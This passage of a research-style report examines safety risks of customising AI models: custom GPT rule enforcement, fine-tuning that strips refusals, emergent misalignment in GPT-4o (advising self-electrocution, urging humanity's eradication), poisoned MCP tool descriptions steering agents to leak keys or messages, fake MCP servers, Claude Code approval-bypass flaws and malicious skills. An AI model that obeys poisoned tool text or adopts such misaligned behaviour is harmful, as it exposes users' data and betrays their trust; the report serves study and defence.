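The type of evidence may explain the difference. A GPT that openly advertises a prohibited service is easy to check, and removing it ends that service, whereas removing a GPT that writes essays achieves little if ordinary ChatGPT will write the same essays.

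Rodriguez and colleagues argue that builders struggle to follow the rules when the base model does not, and that OpenAI should make its models comply before offering them for customisation. Their argument is persuasive for faults inherited from the base model, because only OpenAI can change the weights, and a builder can do little more than add an instruction that the model may not follow. It is less persuasive when a builder deliberately wrote a romantic persona. When a builder amplifies an existing tendency, both parties bear some responsibility, because the builder chose the instructions and OpenAI supplied the model and approved the GPT for its store.

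Some rules complicate this division. An affectionate reply that breaks the rule on companionship in a custom GPT may be acceptable in ordinary ChatGPT, which is not dedicated to companionship. In such cases the base model may have no fault to correct, and OpenAI has to enforce the rule by reviewing the GPT.

Shen and colleagues suggest that platforms put prohibited questions to suspicious GPTs and compare the answers with the original model's, which would help separate what the builder added from what the model already did. The testing would also be cheap. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 writing prompts and judging answers for all 782 GPTs. At that rate, testing three million would cost about $39,000, plus the cost of running the conversations.

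### Retirement and migration to plugins

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs in favour of its 2026 plugins. By August 2026, people with personal accounts could no longer create or publish GPTs, according to a note in the forum thread *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). Creation ended on 26 October in affected Enterprise workspaces. Pickaxe, which sells a competing product, gives the original deadline as 25 September.

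The standard retirement date for these workspaces is 11 December 2026. According to OpenAI's help pages from around the start of November, workspaces with an approved deferral and those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 11 February 2027. Januschewsky (2026) checked OpenAI's guidance on 7 December and, in *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet*, gives 28 February for approved deferrals, so OpenAI may have extended that deadline.

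The retirement dates for other plans are less clear. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* states that the change affects every ChatGPT plan, but its detailed dates apply to Enterprise, and OpenAI tells other customers to follow their own account notice. Blanco (2026), in *Retiro de GPT personalizados*, and Januschewsky both give 11 December as the general retirement date. A personal user may also lose access to a public GPT on an Enterprise date, because the deadline depends on where the builder created the GPT.

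When migrating a GPT to a plugin, builders can carry over its instructions, knowledge files and connected apps. According to Januschewsky, they must set up actions, model choice and sharing again, and each new plugin starts out private. Migration therefore breaks the GPT's old connections to outside servers, and builders must follow the new plugin rules to make the replacement public. The instructions that gave some GPTs a romantic persona can still carry over to a private plugin.

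## Fine-tuning services and the loss of safety training

Unlike building a custom GPT, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The customer supplies examples of the answers they want, and the provider trains the model further on them. The tuned model may answer harmful requests that the original refused, even if every example was harmless. In some experiments, training a model on one kind of bad behavior also made it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

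### How a hosted service works

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for programmers, describes how customers fine-tune a model. The customer prepares a file of sample conversations, each with a prompt and the answer the model should give. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The customer uploads the file, chooses a base model and starts a training job, which may take minutes or hours. OpenAI then issues an identifier for the finished model, which the customer uses to send requests to it instead of to the ordinary model. The customer can later train the tuned model further.

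The customer never gets a copy of the weights. OpenAI holds the training examples, runs the training and produces every answer, so it can intervene at any of these points. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and tune them on their own machine, where no provider can intervene.

Customers have ordinary reasons to pay for fine-tuning. OpenAI points out that training can use more examples than fit in a prompt, that shorter prompts cost less on every request, and that a small, cheap model can learn to do one task very well. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning, reports that the document management software company Docusign more than halved its cost per document and doubled its speed by tuning models. Microsoft's *Announcing new fine-tuning models and techniques in Azure AI Foundry* describes DraftWise, a legal startup that used its own legal data to tune models for drafting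 and reviewing contracts.

### Why refusals are easy to weaken

After a model has learned from a vast amount of text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Fine-tuning on a customer's examples adjusts the same weights that this training changed.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of fine-tuning as

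minimise over Δθ: −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change to them. For each example i, sᵢ is the system prompt, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the answer the customer wants. Training chooses Δθ to make the customer's answers as probable as possible. The sum covers only the customer's examples, so if none of them shows the model refusing a request, the formula doesn't penalize a change that makes refusals rarer.

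Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why fine-tuning on even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. New training may overwrite the effects of earlier training, a common problem in neural networks known as catastrophic forgetting. Or there may be a tension between being helpful and being harmless, so that training on helpful answers makes the model more willing to comply with harmful requests too. They did not establish which explanation is right. They inferred from the speed of the change that safety training had altered the models only superficially.

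### The experiments of 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial service, which had recently begun to offer fine-tuning for that model. They also fine-tuned a small version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. To measure the effect, they assembled 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

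| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. In Llama 2, it adjusted the weights five times. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had learned to carry out harmful instructions in general rather than simply memorising answers.

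Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, of the kind a well-meaning customer might use. Fine-tuning on them did much less damage than fine-tuning on the harmful examples, but still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate more than fivefold. The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own system prompt. Refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently weakened more than others, so a test limited to violence and hate, for example, could have missed much of the problem.

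These figures describe models and safeguards from 2023. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing. Later estimates of the harm from benign fine-tuning are smaller. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one class of models. Rim's study and Qi's used different models and tests, so the difference between their results does not show how much newer models have improved.

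Qi and colleagues also tried mixing examples of harmful requests followed by refusals into the training data, which suits a hosted service because the provider controls the training. Adding 100 of these to the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 250 to the Alpaca dataset lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. None of these mixtures made the model as safe as it had been before tuning.

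### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals is dangerous mainly when someone asks it for something harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a failure that can occur even when the user's question is innocent. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

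They also ran two control experiments, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises. They trained one group of models on secure code and another on insecure code requested for a harmless educational purpose. Neither group showed the effect. The second group had also learned to write flawed code, so flawed code alone cannot be the cause. The difference seems to lie in what the examples implied about the assistant, which in the main experiment was giving dangerous code to people who had not asked for it.

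Even the models that misbehaved most did so only some of the time. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies these models as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programmers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the best-known rate, about 20% of answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the better guide to how often such a model would misbehave, though 6% would still be alarming in a product with many users.

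Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open-weight models. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then compared the two to rule out degradation that any fine-tuning can cause. They repeated this with a different random starting point for each model. Only two models showed the effect both times, and both were very large, with more than 200 billion weights. The effect therefore seems less likely when a customer fine-tunes a small model, at least if the training data is flawed code.

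OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) give the best-developed explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They began by showing that the effect also occurs when the training data is not code. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of the model on each set. Only the incorrect sets caused misalignment, and all of them did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model tuned on incorrect car advice listed bank robbery first. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

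The researchers then compared the models' internal activity before and after tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into potentially interpretable components. In the original training data, one component, which they called the "toxic persona", had been most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its training text, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, since that is an efficient way to make those answers more probable. The model then also picks up those characters' other habits.

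Because researchers intervened in both directions, the evidence is stronger than a correlation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that removing the persona component entirely during training kept the misbehaviour from returning in a second pass through the data, which gentler penalties had failed to do. *Follow the Gradient* describes a related idea from 2026, that general misbehaviour is a more stable solution for training to reach than misbehaviour confined to one task. The cause is still disputed, however. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations rely on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. Domingues and colleagues note that nobody has been able to test the rival accounts against one another because they draw on different data, models and training methods.

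Fine-tuning may also make a model misaligned when the training data is harmless. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports an experiment with two datasets of harmless preferences, one about aesthetics and the other scatological. The tuned models gave misaligned answers 5.88% and 4.52% of the time, about as often as an earlier study had found after training on deliberately bad code (4.01%). These figures come from different studies, and the measured rate depends heavily on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling one misaligned, which is a reason to distrust small differences between published rates. The experiment also weakens the view that only customers with malicious data risk ending up with a misaligned model.

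#### Reversing or avoiding it

A small amount of further fine-tuning can reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. A little over a hundred examples removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, and correct health advice worked almost as well. They also varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. A few mistakes in a customer's large dataset probably won't cause this effect, although Wang and colleagues caution that other researchers have corrupted models with much smaller shares of bad data.

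Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models usually learned their task before they began to misbehave outside it. In five of the seven training runs that produced this misbehavior, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Stopping early enough is harder on OpenAI's hosted service, which saves a copy of the model only after each full pass through the data. The researchers saved one every five steps, and in their experiments the misbehavior started during the first pass. OpenAI's customers can instead lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. In GPT-4o, a much lower rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance.

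### What providers check

Providers can start by screening the training data. Microsoft does this automatically, according to its documentation from March 2025. If it detects content above a set level of severity, the job fails and the customer isn't charged, but gets a message naming the categories of harm. OpenAI had some screening in 2023, but it let through all 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. OpenAI's separate moderation tool flagged 21% of the harmful answers in that set, while GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged every example. Much better screening was therefore possible even then. Screening examples one by one still has known limits, because a dataset can shift a model's behaviour without any single example looking harmful.

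Testing the finished model closes some of that gap, because the tests measure the effect of the training regardless of how the examples looked. Microsoft runs such tests before a customer can deploy a tuned model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI assesses each tuned model in 13 categories, including violence, hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing illegal acts. It blocks a model that fails too often in any category and tells the customer which categories the model failed. The guide does not give the pass marks.

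OpenAI's tests have no category for deception, which matters for emergent misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, deception increased more than any other kind of misbehaviour, by 23.1 percentage points. The tests might still catch such a model through its violent or illegal suggestions, but a model that had mainly become dishonest could pass. A single overall score would not solve this either. Domingues and colleagues tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways.

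After release, a provider can monitor how people use a model. This is harder when the customer is a company with thousands of users, because the provider sees only one account. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced a partial solution on 11 November 2026. Resellers and applications with many clients can attach an anonymous identifier for each end user, which lets Google trace a violation to one user and avoid penalising the whole project. The identifiers apply to Gemini requests generally, not specifically to tuned models.

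There is little published evidence that fine-tuning services check customers' identities. In May 2026, Microsoft described its fine-tuning of GPT-5 as "gated", so customers presumably need approval, but Microsoft could be using approval to ration computing power or select commercial partners rather than to verify identity. OpenAI now offers fine-tuning only to customers who have used its service before. This excludes new customers, including any who might sign up to remove a model's safeguards, but it does little to establish who existing customers are or what they intend to do.

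### Which models customers can tune

The remaining control is the choice of models. Providers' documentation from 2026 shows the following services.

| Provider | Models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family | Existing customers only; no new training from 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini | Generally available as of May 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Gated availability from May 2026 |
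| Microsoft | Open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b | Public preview as of May 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generally available from 20 November 2026 |

The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's models. Tessl, a software vendor, wrote in 2026 that businesses could fine-tune Claude through Amazon's cloud service, but it didn't say which versions.

OpenAI is withdrawing its service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never tuned a model. From 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which is scheduled for 14 January for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. A GPT-4.1 model tuned on the last possible day would therefore be usable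 for about a week, unless OpenAI agreed to sell dedicated capacity for longer. OpenAI's list of scheduled retirements did not include GPT-4.1 nano in mid-November.

OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice, so it would be wrong to call the closure a safety measure on that evidence, even though it will have some of the same effects.

Other fine-tuning services have also narrowed or lagged behind new models. Microsoft offered to keep GPT-4o open for tuning until at least the end of September 2026, but only to those who became tuning customers by 31 March. Google took a long time to offer tuning for the third generation of Gemini. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a forum thread from before June 2026, a customer wrote that the tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro models in their live product would be shut down on 17 June, with no tunable successor. Gemini 3.8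 Flash now fills part of that gap. Google's November announcements of Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon list many features but not tuning.

The commercial models that customers can tune are therefore mostly small or at least a generation behind. OpenAI is due to withdraw even GPT-5, the most capable of its models on Microsoft's list, from its own service on 11 December 2026. This limits the harm a customer can do by removing a model's safeguards, because the tuned model is usually less capable than the newest ones.

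### Is a tuned model a new model?

Qi and colleagues argue that customising a model may undo its original safety, however good, and that every tuned model should pass a new safety test before use. Their results make it hard to defend relying on the base model's test results for every version derived from it. Customers can tune a model more than once, so the argument applies to each round of tuning.

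Calling a fine-tuned model a new model could, however, imply that it needs everything a new model gets before release, including weeks of work by outside experts. Microsoft has spoken of hundreds of customers for tuned GPT-4o models alone. Few of them could pay for testing on that scale, and a model that sorts invoices hardly needs it. It would be more proportionate for the provider to give the model the same harmful requests before and after tuning and compare the answers, much as Qi and colleagues did with 330 instructions and an automated judge. Domingues and colleagues also compare the tuned model with one tuned on the same prompts but good answers, which separates the effect of the customer's data from that of tuning in general.

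The amount of training is a poor guide to how much testing a modified model needs. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, with a few cents' worth of computing, was enough to undo most of its refusals. European Union rules nevertheless use the amount of computing power to help decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties.

Provider and customer would each have to do part of the testing. OpenAI tells customers to run evaluations for their own use, which is reasonable because a school and a law firm face different risks. But on a hosted service only the provider can examine a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona became noticeably more active when just 5% of the training examples were bad. Tests of the model's answers still showed no misalignment at that point, so a customer who sees only the answers would have no warning.

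Closing a fine-tuning service removes the risk from that service, but its customers still have the needs it met. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user who had tuned GPT-4.1 to write fictional characters explained that prompts and retrieved documents had not been enough to give a character a consistent personality. The obvious substitute is an open-weight model. Microsoft could still check a model tuned on its platform, but customers who tune one on their own machines have to run any safety tests themselves, and nobody can stop them from using a model that fails.

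## The Model Context Protocol and unreviewed connections

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets people extend a model without retraining it or asking the company that built it. Anthropic released MCP as an open standard in November 2024. Anyone can write a program that offers tools through MCP, and any AI application that follows the standard can use them.

Before MCP, developers had to write a separate link between each AI application and each tool it used, such as a calendar or a database, so M applications and N tools could need up to M × N links. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one piece of software that follows it, or about M + N in total. For 10 applications and 50 tools, that means 60 instead of as many as 500.

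When each link had to be custom-built, its developer had a chance to consider whether it was safe. MCP makes all 500 connections possible without anyone considering them individually. Users can also connect several tools to one application, and 50 tools make 1,225 possible pairs, some of which will combine access to private data with a way to send it out.

ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code have adopted the protocol, according to TechInformed. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the MCP software kits above 400 million a month, a fourfold rise within the year. The number of users is far lower, because automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly.

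### How a session runs

The program that offers the tools is called an MCP server, even if it runs on the user's own laptop. The AI application contains a client that exchanges messages with the server. The specification's current page on tools, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), uses a weather service as its example.

The client first requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and the input format, which here is a city name or zip code. The application adds this information to the model's context. If the user then asks about the weather, the model writes a tool call, which the application may show to the user for approval. The client sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the model. A server can also request something from the user first, such as a missing detail or a confirmation.

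Until July 2026, client and server began with a handshake that opened a session. Since that month's revision of the protocol, each request carries the protocol version and the application's identity instead, so any copy of a busy server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It states this rule with "SHOULD", which marks a recommendation, and uses "MUST" for requirements.

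### Descriptions that mislead the model

One tool's description can affect what a model does when it is not using that tool, as happened with the AMZPRO plugin in 2023. This is more dangerous when the model's other tools can read files or send email. A description that contains a malicious instruction is called poisoned.

The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and a hostile one. The hostile server's tool descriptions led the application to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. Reviewing the WhatsApp server alone would not have revealed the problem.

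Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often models follow poisoned tool descriptions. They collected 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers and built 1,348 test cases, which language models drafted and people checked. Each case paired an ordinary request with an extra tool that had a poisoned description. In one example, a user asked for a new file, and the description of a supposed security tool contained an instruction to read the user's private login key first. In another, the user asked the model to send an email, and a description contained an instruction to change the recipient.

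An attack counted as successful if the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious instruction. The poisoned tool never had to run, so a user who checked only which tools had run would have seen nothing suspicious.

The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings. The rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode switched off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed in 34.3% of cases and had the highest refusal rate of any model, at below 3%. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction rather than recognising a threat. Changing a detail in a call the user wanted, such as an email address, worked more often (46.7%) than getting the model to make a different call. This is probably also harder for a user to notice in an approval prompt.

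Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is stronger for reasoning than for size. The four Qwen3 models averaged 44.5% with reasoning on and 15.0% with it off. But the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest, at 235 billion, was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

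The experiment recorded the calls that models wrote, with no user present to refuse them, so it may overstate the danger in applications that ask users to approve calls. It may also understate the danger, because the researchers counted an attack as failed if the model called the poisoned tool itself, which happened in 18.9% of failures. Such a call could have done harm if the tool had belonged to a real attacker. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to the models on sale in December 2026.

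A model's score on other prompt injection tests cannot substitute for its score on this one. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8b with malicious instructions placed in tool descriptions, and it followed many of those written for descriptions but almost none of those originally written for tool results.

### Local and remote servers

A malicious server on the user's own computer can do harm without involving the model, whereas a poisoned description works only if the model follows it. A remote server can use what the application sends it and any accounts the user has connected. A local server is a program on the user's machine, and unless the user isolates it, it can usually open whatever the user can, including documents, saved passwords and keys. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification warned developers to treat tools as "arbitrary code execution", meaning that they might run any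 command.

In November 2026 the security vendor Apiiro reported two fake MCP servers on GitHub. The servers supposedly let assistants such as Claude and Cursor check a user's points on two cryptocurrency exchanges, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). Users who followed the installation instructions got one program that steals data and another that tampers with the clipboard. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the malware attacked Windows computers. It started as soon as the assistant launched the server, before the model had called any tool, so asking the user to approve each call would not have stopped it.

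Apiiro traced about $49,900 in payments since February to the clipboard program's 23 cryptocurrency wallets. But the operation had 36 live repositories, so some victims may never have installed an MCP server.

The NSA nevertheless prefers local servers for private data, because sending the data elsewhere creates another chance of a leak. This is sound advice if the user also follows the agency's recommendation to run each tool in a sandbox and block its access to any files and networks it does not need. Without a sandbox, a local server protects the user's data from outsiders but not from the server's author.

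Remote servers from reputable companies can have security flaws too. The German web host Mittwald ran an MCP server that let its customers' assistants handle hosting tasks. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in the server to obtain users' session tokens and broke into 56 projects. A session token is a code that keeps someone signed in, so a thief who has one doesn't need the password.

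Broad permissions make such failures worse. The NSA describes how users of GitHub's MCP server gave it blanket access to their repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private code and publish it in a public repository.

### Code repositories, the registry and reviewed directories

Someone who installs a server straight from a code repository has to judge the author and the code on their own. Sometimes a programming agent makes the choice instead. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that these agents install abandoned servers that appeared in their training data, and that nobody is fixing the serious flaws in those servers.

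The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and mainly checks who is publishing. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that every server has a name tied to a GitHub account or a web domain, and the publisher must prove control of that account or domain. This stops a stranger from publishing under a well-known company's name, but it would not stop an attacker from publishing under their own GitHub account.

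Each registry entry gives a server's name, its description, where to find it and how to start it, but the registry does not hold the server's code. The registry leaves security scanning to the package sites that host the code, such as npm and PyPI, and to the marketplaces that reuse its entries. Its maintainers can remove malware by hand, but the Model Context Protocol moderation policy advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

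For one package format, publishers must supply a hash, a kind of fingerprint of the file. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation on packages, the registry does not check the hash, but applications check it before installing the file. A match shows that the user has received the file the publisher listed, but that file could still be malicious.

The registry's maintainers intend it to supply marketplaces, not to serve users' applications directly. A marketplace can add its own reviews, ratings or scans, as OpenAI does by scanning MCP servers for its 2026 plugin directory. Another could copy the registry's entries without checking them, so users need to know what each directory reviews. Even a careful review may not cover changes made to a server after installation.

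The NSA advises organisations to choose maintained servers, put their code through the strictest audit they have, and keep an internal list of what they run. The official registry does not accept private servers, so a company that wants its own catalogue has to run it separately.

### Two flaws in Claude Code

Reviewing servers does little good if an application starts an unreviewed one without asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads some of its settings from files inside the project it is working on. This lets a team share the same tools, but it also lets anyone who can edit the project change the settings on a colleague's machine. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes what an attacker could do with this. Donenfeld and Vanunu work for Check Point, which sells security products, but Anthropic fixed the flaws they reported and published advisories about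 them.

CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw in how Claude Code handled MCP servers. A project could list servers and the commands that start them, and Claude Code was supposed to ask the user before running those commands. However, the project's settings could approve the servers in advance, which let the project's author bypass the user's approval. In the researchers' test, the command ran while the prompt asking whether to trust the project was still on the screen. They used the flaw first to open a calculator and then to take control of the machine.

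CVE-2026-21852 allowed a project's settings to redirect Claude Code's model requests from Anthropic's address to an attacker's. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust question, and each contained the user's API key, the secret code that gives access to a paid account. A user could therefore expose the key to an attacker just by starting Claude Code in a hostile project.

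ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* gives the flaws severity scores of 8.7 and 5.3 out of 10. I would not treat the second as minor, because Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a key stolen through it could give access to files shared by a whole team, while the first flaw exposed one developer's computer.

| | CVE-2025-59536 | CVE-2026-21852 |
|---|---|---|
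| Check Point reported it | 3 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Anthropic repaired it | 22 September 2025 | 28 December 2025 |
| Anthropic published it | 3 October 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Check Point disclosed the details | 25 February 2026 | 25 February 2026 |

With both repairs, Claude Code starts a project's MCP servers only after the user approves them, whatever the project's settings, and sends no requests until the user has agreed to trust the project. Anthropic had already made the warning more explicit after Check Point reported a related flaw in July 2025. These changes don't protect users who agree to trust a hostile project. Many probably would, since users approve the great majority of Claude Code's ordinary permission requests.

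### The protocol's own rules

The specification contains both requirements and recommendations for developers. The table uses the July 2026 text, except for the rule that authorisation is optional, which comes from the November 2025 revision.

| Rule | Who must apply it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Check tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up outputs | Server | Required |
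| Accept only access tokens issued for this server | Server | Required |
| Distrust a tool's safety labels unless the server is trusted | Application | Required |
| Let a person refuse tool calls | Application | Recommended |
| Show the user a tool's inputs before sending them | Application | Recommended |
| Keep a log of tool use | Application | Recommended |
| Use authorisation at all | Both | Optional |

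Authorisation here means a sign-in procedure based on OAuth, a widely used web standard. The user signs in to a service and approves the connection, and the application receives a token to send with its requests. The Model Context Protocol (2026) security rules require the application to name the server it wants the token for, and require the server to check that the token was meant for it. This prevents one server from using a token at another. A thief can still use a stolen token at the server that issued it, as happened at Mittwald, so it also matters how soon tokens expire. The NSA found that the specification set no requirements for expiring or replacing tokens.

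The July revision also requires applications to check which sign-in service has responded to them, which closes a gap that let an attacker pass off one service as another. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not follow the newer rules.

The safety labels let a server declare, for example, that a tool only reads data or that it can delete things. An application could use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. But a malicious server can give false labels, as the protocol's maintainers acknowledge in a post on the subject (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They therefore call the labels hints and advise developers to rely on sandboxes and network controls for any guarantee. In practice, they write, most applications treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it.

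Anthropic no longer governs the protocol alone. In December 2025 it donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. *MCP Is Growing Up* (AAIF, 2026) introduced developers to the July revision. Core maintainers still make the technical decisions, and they include employees of rival companies, such as Nick Cooper of OpenAI. A group formed to improve the safety labels also includes members from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Cloudflare. These companies build applications and servers, so they could adopt stricter rules in their own products before the specification requires them.

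### Who enforces the rules

The main objection to MCP's guidance is that it leaves enforcement to whoever builds each application and server. The protocol's documentation states this in a line the NSA quotes: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." A draft published through the IETF, the internet standards body, states that the specification has no binding security requirements. The current text does have some, but developers can ignore them as easily as recommendations if nobody checks.

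Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July revision moved still more of the work to developers. The specification gives the example of a shopping basket. Because the protocol no longer has sessions that link one request to the next, the server gives the model a basket number to send back with each later call. The server should check each time that the caller is allowed to use that basket. If its developer forgets to add this check, anyone who learns the number might be able to open someone else's basket. Akamai, which sells security products, makes the same objection but credits the revision with removing older risks such as the hijacking of protocol sessions.

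Some of this is unavoidable, because a standard for exchanging messages cannot control what a program does after receiving one. But the maintainers could require more than they do. Making authorisation optional is reasonable for a server that runs on one person's laptop and takes its credentials from there, but much harder to defend for a remote server that handles private data.

Organisations can also enforce rules at a checkpoint between applications and servers. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies one that examines tool calls and responses, compares tool definitions with earlier versions, and blocks a call if one of its own checks malfunctions. The NSA considers such security proxies immature and advises caution in using them with sensitive data. Checking tool calls also would not have stopped the fake servers on GitHub, which ran their malware before the model made any calls.

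## Malicious skills on open marketplaces in 2026

Writing an MCP server takes some programming, but anyone can make a skill from a single text file. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard two months later. Li and colleagues report that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Community marketplaces came to list hundreds of thousands of skills, and by early 2026 criminals were using skills listed there to spread malware.

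### How an agent loads a skill

Every skill's folder contains a file called SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and other documents. Li and colleagues give the example of a PDF skill that contains a text-extraction script and instructions on when to run it.

The agent loads these parts in stages so that a large collection of skills doesn't fill the model's context. At start-up, it adds the name and description of every installed skill to the system prompt. If a user then asks for a table from a PDF, the model matches the request to the PDF skill's description and reads the full instructions. It opens other documents or runs the script only if the instructions require it.

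When the agent runs a skill's script, the model receives the output but not the code. If a script that extracts text from PDFs also sent the user's passwords to a stranger, the model would still get the text and have no sign of a problem. As with plugins and MCP tools, the author also writes the description that the model uses to choose a skill, and nothing checks that the skill's instructions match that description.

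### What one approval allows

Li and colleagues write A for everything an agent can do and D for the part of A that a skill declares. Someone who installs the PDF skill approves D, which is reading PDFs and saving the results. But the agent carries out the skill's instructions with all its own permissions, so the skill can use anything in A, such as sending email or deleting files. The difference, A \ D, is authority that the user granted without being asked about it, and security researchers call it the consent gap.

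The approval also covers every later session and every kind of action, and it stays in force even if someone changes the skill's files.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 demonstration in which Cato CTRL, the research team of a network security vendor, built a skill called "GIF Creator" that seemed to convert images. Once a user had approved it, the skill could download and run real ransomware without another prompt.

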